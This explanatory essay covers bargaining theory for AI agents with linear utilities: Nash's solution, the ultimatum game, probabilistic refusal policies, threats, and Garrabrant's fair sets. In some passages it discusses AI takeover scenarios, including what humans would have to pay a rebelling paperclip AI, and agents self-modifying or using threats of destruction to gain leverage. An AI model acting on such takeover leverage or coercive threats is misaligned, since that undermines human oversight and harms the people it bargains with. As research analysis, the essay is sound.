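# Dividing a shared resource among AI agents with linear utilities: ultimatums, Shapley values and threats of destruction

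## The problem: one resource, different goals, and utility that is linear in the amount

A bargaining problem arises when several parties could do better by agreeing than by failing to agree, but each prefers a different agreement. Here, several AI agents bargain over one divisible resource, such as matter, energy or computing power, and each would use it for a different goal. One would make paperclips, another would make staples, and a third would use the resource for human welfare. In AI safety, paperclips and staples are stock examples that stand for any goal an AI system might end up with that its developer did not intend.

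In a simple example, three agents, A, B and C, each hold 30 of the 90 units of a resource. With one unit, A can make 1,000 paperclips, B can make 400 staples, and C can support one good human life. These rates are the same from the first unit to the ninetieth, and each agent cares only about the total of its own product. Each agent therefore has linear utility, meaning that every additional unit of the resource is worth as much to it as the one before.

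An agent's utility is a numerical score for how good an outcome is by that agent's own standards. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950), which founded the modern theory of bargaining, derives these scores from choices between gambles. If an agent's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, there is a scoring under which it always picks the option with the higher average score. If a scoring u works, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, so utility has no natural zero or unit. Every agent in Nash's theory has what he calls a "linearity property", meaning that a gamble's utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. It is a further assumption that utility is linear in the amount of a resource, and someone who prefers a sure $40 to a coin flip for $100 does not satisfy it.

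The disagreement point is what each party gets if they don't reach an agreement. If A, B and C would keep what they hold, it is 30 for each. The surplus is how much the total under agreement exceeds the total at the disagreement point. In that case it is zero, but it would be 18 if pooling their machinery let the three get as much from 90 units as they would otherwise get from 108. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes in which no party can gain unless another loses. A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome, given the feasible outcomes and the disagreement point. Because the agents can hand units to one another and all value them linearly, they have what economists call transferable utility, so a single number describes how much a coalition can divide among its members. For A and B together, that number is 60.

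### What a flat frontier does

Suppose A and B divide 60 units. On a graph with A's share on one axis and B's on the other, the frontier is a straight line from (60, 0) to (0, 60). With three agents it is a flat triangle. Measuring the shares in paperclips and staples instead changes the line's slope but keeps it straight. Moving along the line always takes from one agent exactly as much of the resource as it gives the other, so a small sacrifice by one never brings a large benefit to the other. With diminishing returns, the frontier would bulge outward, and a split near the middle would be better than either end.

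Gambles don't help either, because linearity in the amount, combined with Nash's linearity in probabilities, gives a sure share p of everything exactly the same utility as a probability p of getting everything. Anna Salamon, in the talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, which reported joint work with Carl Shulman, contrasted flipping a coin for the universe with splitting it down the middle. For agents with diminishing returns, the sure half is much better, so two of them both gain by splitting. Two linear agents are indifferent between the options, so they have a reason to settle instead of fighting only if the contest would destroy some of the resource or working together would produce more of it.

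It also follows that a small share of the resource won't persuade a linear agent to give up a good chance of taking all of it. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers an AI that values paperclips linearly and has a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels. Humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation the better choice. Even to get it to do a task that lowers its chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%, they would have to offer almost 2% of the universe.

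For comparison, another agent's utility from w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. This agent has the same 50% chance of takeover and believes there is only a 51% chance that humans will keep their promise to pay. It cooperates if 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) exceeds 0.5, so a payment x of about $394 is enough. Salamon made the same comparison using an agent whose goal is to make copies of something up to a cap. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the cap, the agent prefers that trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of the whole. If reaching the cap takes the whole universe, it prefers the 10% chance.

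### Why adding up utilities fails

Maximising the sum of the agents' utilities gives the whole resource to one agent when the frontier is flat. If A gets 1.01 utility per unit and B gets 1.00, every unit adds more to the sum if it goes to A. But these numbers are arbitrary, because multiplying either agent's utility by a positive number doesn't change its preferences. If the whole resource could make 1,000 paperclips for A or 400 staples for B, counting paperclips and staples gives everything to A, but measuring A's utility in boxes of 1,000 paperclips gives everything to B.

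Summing utilities would require a principled way to fix their units, and Stuart Armstrong proposed one in *Gains from trade* (2013). His motivating case was a negotiation between a galactic republic and a slug that may own one leaf, where weighing their preferences equally would give the slug a sizeable part of the galaxy's output. Armstrong sets each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and to 1 at the outcome where that party fully controls the other's decisions. The most the republic could gain is a leaf and the most the slug could gain is a galaxy, so the leaf is worth one point to the republic and the galaxy is worth one point to the slug. The parties then maximise the sum, which the republic's wishes dominate. He rejected Nash's alternative of multiplying utilities because he thought a product of utilities has no intrinsic meaning.

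In the comments, Wei Dai tried the proposal on two linear agents. Suppose Alice owns 31 units and Carol owns 29. Alice could gain at most 29 and Carol at most 31, so the rule counts each unit as 1/29 for Alice and 1/31 for Carol, and awards all 60 units to Alice. If two units moved from Alice to Carol before the talks started, Carol would get everything. Another commenter pointed out that the rule can give an agent a reason to refuse extra units. If Alice were offered 5 more units on condition that Carol got 9, they would hold 36 and 38. Both would be richer before the talks, but Alice would have to refuse, because the rule would award everything to Carol if she accepted.

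Armstrong agreed that maximising any sum over a straight line lands on one of its ends, but he replied that an agent that doesn't know whom it will meet should not mind, since it is as likely to be on the winning end as the losing one. This holds only if the agent's uncertainty is very symmetric. An agent that expects to meet either someone slightly richer or someone with almost nothing faces a 50% chance of losing everything and a 50% chance of a trivial gain. Armstrong agreed that such an agent would prefer a different rule.

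### Nash's solution and the equal split of the surplus

Nash asked what a reasonable rule would have to look like and found that a short list of conditions leaves only one. He took two rational bargainers of equal skill who know each other's preferences, set both utilities to zero at the disagreement point, and let the feasible outcomes form a set S with no dents or gaps, which the option of gambling between outcomes guarantees. The rule should not depend on the units of either utility function. Beyond that he assumed three things:

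- Efficiency: the rule never picks an outcome when another would be better for both.
- Symmetry: if S looks the same with the two parties swapped, both get the same utility.
- Independence: if the rule picks some point from a large set, and the set then shrinks but still contains that point, the rule picks it again.

The only rule that satisfies all of this is to choose the point with the largest product of utilities, u₁ × u₂. To prove this, we can rescale the utilities so that this point becomes (1, 1). All of S then lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If a point of S lay above that line, the segment joining it to (1, 1) would also be in S, because S is convex, and part of that segment would have a product greater than 1, which is the maximum in S. We can then draw a large square that contains S, is symmetric between the parties and has one side along the line. By efficiency and symmetry,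 the rule must choose (1, 1) for the square, so by independence it must also choose (1, 1) for S. Changing either party's units multiplies every product by the same constant, so it can't change which point has the largest product, though it can change which has the largest sum.

Nash's example shows how much a common currency changes a bargain. Bill and Jack barter small goods, each with a listed value to each boy. Without money, the product of their gains is largest when Bill trades four items for three of Jack's, which leaves Bill 12 points better off and Jack 5. If the same values are in dollars and the boys can pay each other, they maximize their total gain by giving each good to whoever values it more. That total is $18, which Nash's solution splits into $9 each. Nash observed that when utility is linear in money, the feasible gains form a right triangle with two equal sides, and each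 bargainer gets the same profit.

This equal profit holds for any number of parties and does not require all of Nash's conditions. Let R be the total, dᵢ what party i gets at the disagreement point, and D the sum of the dᵢ. Assume that D is at most R and that the rule allows only divisions that give each party i at least dᵢ, since a party would refuse anything less.

1. Measure each party's utility in units of the resource and count from its disagreement payoff, so that what matters is its gain, vᵢ = xᵢ − dᵢ. A rule that ignores how utilities are scaled must give the same answer after this change.
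2. The feasible gains are now all the lists of non-negative numbers that add up to at most R − D. Swapping any two parties leaves this set exactly as it was, so a symmetric rule gives everyone the same gain.
3. An efficient rule leaves nothing over, so the n equal gains add up to R − D, and each is (R − D)/n.

Party i therefore receives

xᵢ = dᵢ + (R − D)/n,

its disagreement payoff plus an equal share of the surplus. The argument never used independence, the most disputed of Nash's conditions, because it implies that a party loses nothing when all the unchosen options that favour it disappear. So rules that reject independence agree here too. The best-known is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. On a flat frontier both rules land on the same point, and the long-running dispute between their supporters has no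 bearing on the split.

The disagreement point does affect the shares. Suppose A, B and C would each keep 30 units if talks failed. If the total is 90, there is no surplus and each ends with 30. If pooling yields 108, each ends with 36. Now suppose the total is 90, but if talks failed B would lose 12 units, C would lose 6 and A would lose nothing. The disagreement point is then (30, 18, 24), the surplus is 18, and the shares are 36 for A, 24 for B and 30 for C. All three started with 30 units, but A has gained 6 at B's expense, while C still has 30.

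Under the formula for three parties, an agent that raises its own disagreement payoff by one unit raises its share by two thirds of a unit, and an agent that lowers someone else's by one unit raises its share by a third. An agent with linear utility will do either whenever it gains more than it gives up. Nash's 1950 model excludes the second option by assuming that neither bargainer can affect the other without the other's consent. Agents that can do so can use threats to move the disagreement point. With three parties, A and B might also make a deal that excludes C if a general agreement fails. The formula doesn't account for such deals, but the Shapley value does, because it depends on what every coalition could achieve.

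### Are AI systems' goals linear?

According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, an AI is linear in resources only if it values its product linearly and values nothing else, correctly believes that resources convert into the product at a constant rate, and chooses what it believes serves its goal best. Few people expect a real system to have such a pure goal, but an AI with mixed goals might behave in much the same way. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that combining a satiable preference with an insatiable one makes the whole set insatiable. An AI with a hundred modest wishes and one open-ended wish will still want whatever is left over. But insatiable is a weaker condition than linear. An agent whose utility grows with the logarithm of its resources also never has enough,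 but it values its second galaxy far less than its first and would take a modest sure share over a gamble for everything.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) addresses linear utility more directly. It argues that after superintelligence arrives, people would be so rich that they would quickly exhaust their preferences that have diminishing returns, and any linear preferences would determine how they spend the rest. Selection may also favor linear utility, because people with diminishing returns would tend to trade risky claims on distant resources for safe claims on nearby ones, so most resources would end up with those who value them linearly.

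Salamon argued in the other direction. An agent whose goal would not be satisfied even with the whole universe should give some small probability, say 1 in 10²⁰, to strange physics that would allow 10²⁰⁰ copies of whatever it wants. That tiny chance then dominates its calculations, so it mostly wants to run physics experiments. Doubling the size of the laboratory doesn't double the chance of a breakthrough, so an agent that is linear in copies could have steeply diminishing returns in ordinary matter. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers a more ordinary example, an AI that mostly wants to help but has also picked up a drive to score well on its tasks, which a developer could satisfy at almost no cost.

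There is limited evidence about current models. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure number of game tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none, and looked for the sure amount at which each model switched from the gamble. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. Because the sure offers came in whole tokens, an exactly risk-neutral model would score about 9.5. Across a wider set of scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed close to risk-neutral and made no allowance for diminishing returns in the goods at stake. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, especially on behalf of a human, switching at 7.98 tokens for a human and 9.10 for itself.

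As the expected value of a dollar gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash increased the discount they applied to it from about 5% to about 15%, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from no discount to about 8%. All the bets were hypothetical, and Mikaelson and colleagues did not separate a dislike of risk from placing less value on each additional unit of the good. Still, a model that reliably chooses the option with the higher expected value behaves much like an agent with linear utility when negotiating over quantities, regardless of what, if anything, it wants.

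### Diminishing returns and goods that several parties value

Human preferences are the clearest exception to linear utility. Most people would not trade a comfortable life for a small chance at a galaxy, so an agent that bargains for actual humans, as C might, probably has diminishing returns. This affects how the resource is split as well as how much it takes to keep the peace. Suppose A and C divide 60 units, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. If both have linear utility, each gets 30. If C's utility is instead the square root of its share, Nash's product (60 − c) × √c is largest at c = 20, a third of the total. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives C about 22.9. The party with diminishing returns gets less under both rules, and the choice of rule, which makes no difference when both utilities are linear, now changes C's share by almost 3 units.

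Linear agents can also increase the total value available to them if there is something they all value. Forethought calls this a moral public good, meaning something that many parties want to exist for its own sake, whoever provides it. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else cares about, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values, though only a thousandth as much as their own simulations. Acting separately, everyone chooses simulations. If they all switch, each person gets a million galaxies of civilisations instead of one galaxy of simulations, and is a thousand times better off. Trade between two linear agents with no goals in common can at best about double what each has, and only if some hybrid product serves both goals almost perfectly.

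The same calculation works for three parties. Let A, B and C each value a unit spent on a common project, such as a library of all knowledge, half as much as a unit spent on their own goal. If each spends its 30 units on its own goal, each gets a utility of 30. If all 90 units go to the library, each gets 45. All parties gain from the switch whenever the number of parties times the relative value of the common good exceeds 1, and here that product is 1.5.

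Getting all three agents to fund the library is harder. If B and C fund it and A keeps its 30 units for paperclips, A gets 30 from the paperclips and 30 from the library, which is more than the 45 it would get by contributing. B and C have the same incentive. Forethought looked for voluntary contracts that would solve this and found none that was robust. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs fails when one party refuses, while tolerating a few refusals gives each agent a reason to refuse. An agent that expects the contract might even modify itself to stop caring about the library, so that nobody asks it to contribute. Forethought tentatively favoured governments that can tax.

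## The ultimatum game: how a final offer and the power to refuse shape demands

Nash's solution gives two linear agents equal gains because his model treats them identically. In the ultimatum game, they differ only in that one of them can make an offer and the other can't. Two players have a pie of 10 units. The proposer suggests giving the responder q units and keeping 10 − q. They get these shares if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise. They play once, and the responder can't make a counteroffer.

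Few real negotiations have rules this rigid, but many end up in the same position. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky 2016), a reference page on decision theory, gives the example of a town with one used car for sale and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale creates a surplus of $3,000. If the buyer convincingly refuses to pay more than $5,300, the owner can take a tenth of the surplus or none of it, like a responder offered 1 unit out of 10.

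### Backward induction and the other equilibria

Backward induction solves a game by starting from the last decision, which here is the responder's. One unit is better than none, so a responder that cares only about its own units accepts any offer of 1 or more. Knowing this, the proposer offers 1 and keeps 9. The responder might also accept 0, since it gets nothing either way. If the players can divide the pie more finely, the offer shrinks to the smallest positive amount. Araujo and Uhlig (2026) point out in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* that human behaviour departs a long way from this prediction, and people often refuse low offers.

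Every other split can nonetheless result from a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. Suppose the responder accepts offers of 7 or more and refuses anything less, and the proposer offers 7. The proposer would get nothing if it offered less and would keep fewer units if it offered more. The responder can't do better either, because no other policy gets more than 7 from a proposer that offers 7. The same argument works for any other number.

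Backward induction excludes these equilibria because it assumes that no player will carry out a plan once doing so would leave that player worse off. If the responder plans to refuse everything below 7 and the proposer offers 6 anyway, the responder loses 6 units by refusing and the proposer loses 4. The policy is therefore a threat to destroy the pie. The responder declares that it will harm the proposer unless it gets its way, and it has no other reason to do that harm. A policy of refusing everything below 5 is also such a threat, even though demanding half sounds reasonable.

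Outside the laboratory, no rule makes the proposer's offer final, so the proposer usually needs a threat as well. The buyer of the used car would rather pay $5,400 than go without the car, so walking away at that price would hurt both buyer and seller.

### Responders that the proposer can predict

What a responder should do depends partly on how it makes decisions. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best consequences. Accepting an offer of 1 unit makes the responder 1 unit richer, so a causal responder accepts. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. The responder has already seen the offer when it chooses, so its choice gives it no new evidence about what the proposer offered. Refusing would only be news that it gets nothing instead of 1 unit, so an evidential responder accepts too.

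Logical decision theory treats a choice as the output of a procedure that others may have predicted, and it picks the output that leads to the best outcome, counting its effect on those predictions. This matters if the proposer can read the responder's source code or simulate it, as one AI might be able to do with another. The responder's policy towards low offers then affects which offer it gets.

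Suppose a causal proposer simulates a logical responder and finds that it refuses everything below 9. The proposer then does best by offering 9 and keeping 1. If the roles are reversed, the logical proposer offers the causal responder 1 and keeps 9. The causal agent gets 1 unit in both cases, so it gains nothing from making the final offer against this kind of opponent.

It is much less clear what happens between two logical agents. If a proposer gives 9 to any responder that has rewritten itself to accept only 9, every responder has a reason to rewrite itself that way. A responder that accepts 1 from any proposer that has rewritten itself to offer only 1 creates the same incentive for proposers. Each agent wants to commit first, but "first" has no obvious meaning when both are predicting each other before either has acted. If both commit, they destroy the pie. Yudkowsky describes this as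 precommitment warfare, and his proposal for avoiding it relies on each agent having a fair point, which is a split it considers fair by whatever rule it uses.

### Accepting an unfair deal only when the other side loses by it

The proposal began as a response to a problem with bargaining solutions. Stuart Armstrong had argued that any rule that always picks an efficient outcome gives someone, in some situation, a reason to lie about their preferences. That July, Armstrong (2013) showed in *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* that under Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a player who knows everyone's preferences can force any outcome that both sides prefer to the disagreement point. The player does this by declaring every other outcome worse than no deal. If the two are dividing 10 whole units, for example, one could claim to prefer no deal to any share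 except 9. The rule then picks 9 to 1 because it is the only deal left. If both players lie in this way, they usually end up at the disagreement point.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) gave up some efficiency to remove the incentive. He considered two agents that can read each other's code and play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over the four rounds, each agent gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

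Now suppose B is willing to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that A cooperates in all four. A would get 9 and B would get 14. A would do better by accepting than by letting the talks fail. But if it accepted, every agent that could read its code would offer it the same deal, so A should refuse.

B might sincerely believe, without trying to exploit anyone, that 11 for A and 13 for B is fair. A still can't accept that split without rewarding agents for adopting self-serving ideas of fairness. But A can accept 10 for itself and 11 for B, which leaves both with more than 8. B then gets less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing with A, so A isn't rewarding B for its different idea of fairness. Likewise, B can accept the deal because A gets less than the 11 that B thinks A deserves.

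Yudkowsky's rule is to accept a deal that is unfair to you only if the other side also does worse than it would at your fair point. He suggested that each agent prepare a list of outcomes that starts at its fair point and gets worse for both sides at every step, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), where the first number is the agent's own payoff. The list should stop well before the disagreement point. Two agents with moderately different ideas of fairness would meet somewhere in the middle, and an agent that made its list more selfish would do worse against the other's list.

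### Refusing at random

The responder in the ultimatum game can only accept or refuse, so it can't reduce both shares slightly. But it can refuse at random, which has the same effect on average for linear agents. To a linear agent, an 83% chance of 6 units is worth the same as 4.98 units for certain.

In Yudkowsky's later version of the policy, in *Ultimatum Game*, a responder with a fair point of 5 accepts every offer of 5 or more. It accepts a lower offer q with a probability just under 5/(10 − q). The proposer keeps 10 − q if the responder accepts, so its expected gain from a lower offer is just under (10 − q) × 5/(10 − q) = 5, which is less than the 5 it would keep by offering 5. In the table below, the acceptance probability is 5/(10 − q) rounded down to a whole percentage, so the proposer's expected gain falls slightly with every unit it withholds.

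| Offer to responder | Proposer asks to keep | Probability of acceptance | Proposer's expected gain | Responder's expected gain | Expected loss to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 4.98 | 3.32 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 7 | 71% | 4.97 | 2.13 | 2.90 |
| 2 | 8 | 62% | 4.96 | 1.24 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 9 | 55% | 4.95 | 0.55 | 4.50 |

A responder that always refused offers below 5 would deter a calculating proposer just as well. A commenter on Kennedy's *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an essay about using the policy in everyday life, raised this objection and added that random acceptance might tempt an optimistic proposer to gamble on a low offer. But the policy handles errors and honest disagreement better. If the proposer thinks 4.99 is fair and the responder thinks 5 is fair, a strict threshold destroys the entire pie. With random refusals, the responder refuses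 4.99 only about 0.2% of the time, which destroys 0.02 units on average.

In general, if the proposer believes it should keep 5 + e units, the responder refuses with a probability of about e/(5 + e), and the expected loss is 10e/(5 + e). For small disagreements, this is roughly twice the amount in dispute. The responder bears nearly all of the loss. When the proposer offers 4, its expected gain is 4.98 instead of 5, while the responder's is 3.32 instead of 5. Compared with simply accepting the 4, the responder gives up 0.68 units in expectation to ensure that nobody profits from offering 4.

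Before a performance review, Kennedy tried the policy by telling the boss the probability that Kennedy would stay at the company after each outcome: 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average rating, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after being put on an improvement plan. The rating was average. Kennedy rolled a six on a ten-sided die and stayed.

A responder that can publish its policy in advance might try to get more than 5 units. Another commenter on Kennedy's essay suggested accepting with a probability equal to the square of the share offered, to push the proposer towards giving up nearly everything. The proposer's best response is to offer two thirds of the pie, which the responder accepts with probability 4/9. The proposer then expects about 1.5 units and the responder about 3, which is less than the 5 it would get from an even split.

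A greedy responder can design a better policy than this. It could always accept 9 and accept any lower offer with a probability just low enough to keep the proposer's expected gain below 1. A causal proposer would give in and offer 9. Yudkowsky's proposer treats this demand the way his responder treats a low offer. It offers 9 with a probability of at most 55% and otherwise makes an offer that the responder will refuse. The responder then expects at most 4.95 units, so it would have done better asking for 5.

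The probabilities in the table assume that the proposer knows which policy it is facing. If some responders are more compliant, the others have to refuse more often. In Yudkowsky's example, most responders accept an offer of 3 70% of the time, which gives the proposer an average of 4.90, but a few accept it 90% of the time, which gives the proposer 6.30. If more than 1 in 14 responders are compliant, a proposer that can't tell them apart does better on average by offering 3 than 5.

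The table also assumes that the proposer has linear utility. A proposer whose utility is the square root of its share dislikes the risk of a refusal, so the responder could accept an offer of 4 up to 91% of the time without making that offer attractive to the proposer. Linear proposers are harder to deter than risk-averse ones, and disagreements with them waste more of the pie.

### When a refusal costs the demander something

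In many negotiations a refusal doesn't leave the demander at zero. It may have promised to do something that hurts both sides, or it may have somewhere else to go. Suppose that the fair outcome is worth f to the demander, that it demands an outcome worth x, and that a refusal costs it d. If the other party gives in with probability p, the demander's expected payoff is px − (1 − p)d. Making the demand is worse for it than the fair outcome if

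px − (1 − p)d < f,

which rearranges to

p < (f + d)/(x + d).

So the other party should give in with a probability just under (f + d)/(x + d). With d = 0, f = 5 and x = 10 − q, this is the rule for the ultimatum game. The formula also covers an example from a reader's comment on Yudkowsky's 2013 post. B wants 13, A thinks 12 is fair, and failure would leave B with 8, so d = −8. The limit is (12 − 8)/(13 − 8), or 80%. The reader proposed accepting exactly 80% of the time, but that makes B indifferent between the fair deal and the unfair one, so A needs to accept slightly less often. The limit depends only on the ratio of two differences in the demander's own utility, so it doesn't matter where that utility's zero is or how large its units are.

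Mikhail Samin extended the policy from ultimatums to threats in 2024, using a game of Chicken as an example. Two drivers head towards each other. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If only one swerves, it loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. A fair solution is to toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver an average of 2. Now suppose one driver commits to going straight. With f = 2, x = 5 and d = 100, the limit is 102/105, or about 97%. If the other driver swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver's expected payoff is 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the average of 2 from the coin toss.

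The driver that swerves 97% of the time expects to lose 3.97. If it always swerved, it would lose only 1, but opponents would always gain by going straight. If it never swerved, it would lose 100 against any opponent that had actually committed to going straight. A 3% chance of a crash is enough to deter the driver making the threat, because that driver would lose so much in one.

Threats are much harder to handle when the threatener loses little by carrying them out. Suppose B holds 30 units, and A can destroy all of them by giving up 1 unit of its own. A demands 12 of B's units, and B thinks the fair number is 0. The limit is (0 + 1)/(12 + 1), so B should give in less than 8% of the time. If this deters A, B keeps all 30 units. But A may have reasons to commit to making the threat whatever B's policy is, and to carrying it out if B refuses. B then expects to keep about 1.4 units, when it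 could have kept 18 by giving in. How well B's policy works therefore depends on how likely it is to influence A beforehand.

If the demander gains something from a refusal, d is negative and the limit is lower. A party that wants 8 when 5 is fair, and would get 2 if refused, faces a limit of (5 − 2)/(8 − 2), or 50%. If it would get 5 or more when refused, the limit is zero or negative. No probability of refusal can then deter it, because even a certain refusal leaves it at least as well off as the fair outcome. A bank that will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage may be in this position. The bank would repossess the house for its own sake, so it isn't making a threat in the sense used here, and an owner who refused to pay on principle would just lose the house.

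### Second offers

The policy fails if the proposer can make another offer after a refusal. Suppose the responder treats every offer separately and uses the probabilities in the table. The proposer first offers 1, which the responder accepts 55% of the time, and raises the offer by 1 after each refusal, up to 5. The players always reach a deal, and on average the proposer gets 8.32 units and the responder 1.68.

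Resolving to ignore further unfair offers after its first refusal doesn't help the responder much. The proposer can offer 1 and then 5, which gives it 0.55 × 9 + 0.45 × 5 = 7.2 units on average. A refusal now leads to a deal worth 5 to the proposer, instead of leaving it with nothing. In the general formula, this means d = −5, so the limit on the probability of accepting the opening offer is (5 − 5)/(9 − 5), which is zero. The responder should therefore reject every unfair offer except the last, and randomise only over that one. Samin similarly advises the responder to refuse the first offer, explain the policy, and make clear that a random refusal will end the talks.

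The same problem arises when the other side can find another partner. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that punishing an unfair price by selling a buyer only half as many paperclips is useless if the buyer can get the same offer from another seller, because the buyer would end up with all its paperclips at the lower price.

A responder that treats its refusal as final can also miss worthwhile trades. A buyer might come back with a better offer because another deal fell through or because it has learned something about the goods. But a responder that reopens talks can't easily tell whether the new offer reflects a real change or is a tactic. Readers raised this problem with Samin, and the discussion produced no rule that solves it.

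Repetition can also favour the responder. In the simulations in *Evolution of Fairness in the Not Quite Ultimatum Game* (2014), players made decisions probabilistically and could continue after a refusal. The randomness led proposers to offer more to avoid rejection, and the extra rounds helped responders by letting them wait for a good offer. The responders' acceptance thresholds evolved, so they could become more patient when waiting earned them more. The responder in the example above does badly because it accepts 1 unit more than half the time even though a better offer is coming.

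### Unknown payoffs, and demands from stones

To calculate the limit, the responder has to know x, f and d. If it is unsure, it can use the most cautious values it considers plausible. For example, a responder that knows only that the proposer would keep between 6 and 9 units should accept with probability just under 5/9. Samin recommends never giving in to a threat from an agent whose payoffs are completely unknown, because any chance of giving in might make the threat worthwhile.

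This advice is meant for demands that were made because someone expected them to work, and taking it literally in other cases is dangerous. A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards the car knows nothing about the boulder's payoffs but should still swerve, because swerving doesn't cause more boulders to roll down the hill. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a farmer, who should harvest a field even if it yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

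This gives agents a reason to pose as boulders. A company can hand its complaints to staff who have no authority to offer a refund, so that customers face something that won't respond to anything they do. Samin's answer is to look at who benefits from the inflexibility. If the company made the staff inflexible because it expected customers to give up, then customers should treat the inflexibility as the company's own demand. In principle this stops the disguise from working, but the target has to work out why an agent is inflexible, and a stronger opponent might be able to hide the reason.

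### Giving each side what the other thinks is fair

In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2013 post, Armstrong proposed a way to waste less. Each party names the split it considers fair and receives the amount that the other party's split assigns to it. Suppose the proposer thinks a fair split is 6 for itself and 4 for the responder, while the responder thinks it is 5 each. The proposer gets 5, the responder gets 4, and 1 unit is wasted. Under random refusal, the same disagreement gives them 4.98 and 3.32 on average and wastes 1.7.

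A responder in the ultimatum game can't impose this result by accepting or refusing a single offer, but two agents with linear utilities could agree on a lottery that is worth the same to them. A 50% chance of the 6 to 4 split, a 40% chance of the 5 to 5 split and a 10% chance that both get nothing gives them expected payoffs of 5 and 4.

Neither party can raise or lower its own payoff by exaggerating, because its payoff depends only on what the other party says. The proposer gets 5 whether it claims to deserve 5, 6 or all 10, so nothing stops it from claiming 10 and leaving the responder with nothing. One commenter imagined "pirates", agents that choose whatever is best for themselves and break ties by choosing what is worst for the other party, and argued that controlling them requires some incentive, though even a tiny penalty for unfair claims would be enough. A little noise in a perfectly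 indifferent agent's reasoning could also change the result.

Armstrong acknowledged that parties could use their statements as threats in any earlier negotiation, by promising to be more generous if the other was and meaner if it wasn't. He thought every system had this weakness. Other readers pointed out that his rule is Yudkowsky's with the penalty for an unfair claim set to zero. The choice is then how large to make the penalty. A larger one gives the other side more reason to moderate its claims, but wastes more when the disagreement is sincere. The objection to a zero penalty is that it leaves agents indifferent, so the best penalty against an opponent that calculates accurately seems to be very small.

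### A version for any number of players

In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) turned the 2013 idea into a procedure for games with any finite number of players. Each player has a fair set, the set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in every player's fair set.

Such an outcome might not exist if players could choose any fair sets they liked. Garrabrant therefore requires that, whatever the other players do, each player has at least one response that leaves it unexploited. These responses must form a convex set, so that mixing two of them gives another, and they must not change abruptly as the others change their behaviour. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one outcome is in all the fair sets. The set of such outcomes is closed and bounded, so it contains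 one that is best for the first player. Choosing that outcome, and breaking any ties by what is best for the second player, then the third, and so on, gives a Pareto optimal result.

His examples use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If the players cooperate with probabilities p and q, their expected payoffs are 2q − p and 2p − q. First, suppose each player considers itself exploited if the other gets more. The fair sets then overlap where p = q, and the best outcome in that overlap is for both to always cooperate and get 1 each.

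In another example, each player thinks that it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. Each is willing to accept less, but for every unit by which its payoff falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other get 0.1 less than 0.8. If both end up with the same payoff u, then u = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − u), so u is about 0.77. Armstrong's rule would give each of them 0.8. The penalty accounts for the difference of about 0.03, and they lose the remaining 0.2 because they disagree about how often each should cooperate.

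A third example shows that the procedure does little to protect a player that demands nothing for itself. Suppose the first player considers any outcome fair as long as it cooperates, and the second objects only to getting less than the first. Then every outcome in which the first player cooperates is allowed. All of these are Pareto optimal, including the one in which the second player always defects, and Garrabrant's procedure picks among them arbitrarily.

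### Fairness as an input

Garrabrant proved that agents with suitable fair sets can always find an outcome they all accept, but he did not show that a rational agent would choose any particular fair set. Similarly, nobody has derived Yudkowsky's policy for the ultimatum game from a decision theory. Yudkowsky presented it in 2016 as an informal suggestion about how two logical agents might behave, and said that no plausible system had yielded a formal solution. The calculation shows that a proposer facing the policy does best by offering 5, but the same reasoning shows that a proposer facing a responder that demands 9 does best by offering 9. The offer of 5 is special because the players expect each other to regard it as fair. This expectation is reasonable for two linear agents in symmetric positions, since every rule that is efficient, symmetric and independent of how utilities are scaled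 also splits the surplus equally.

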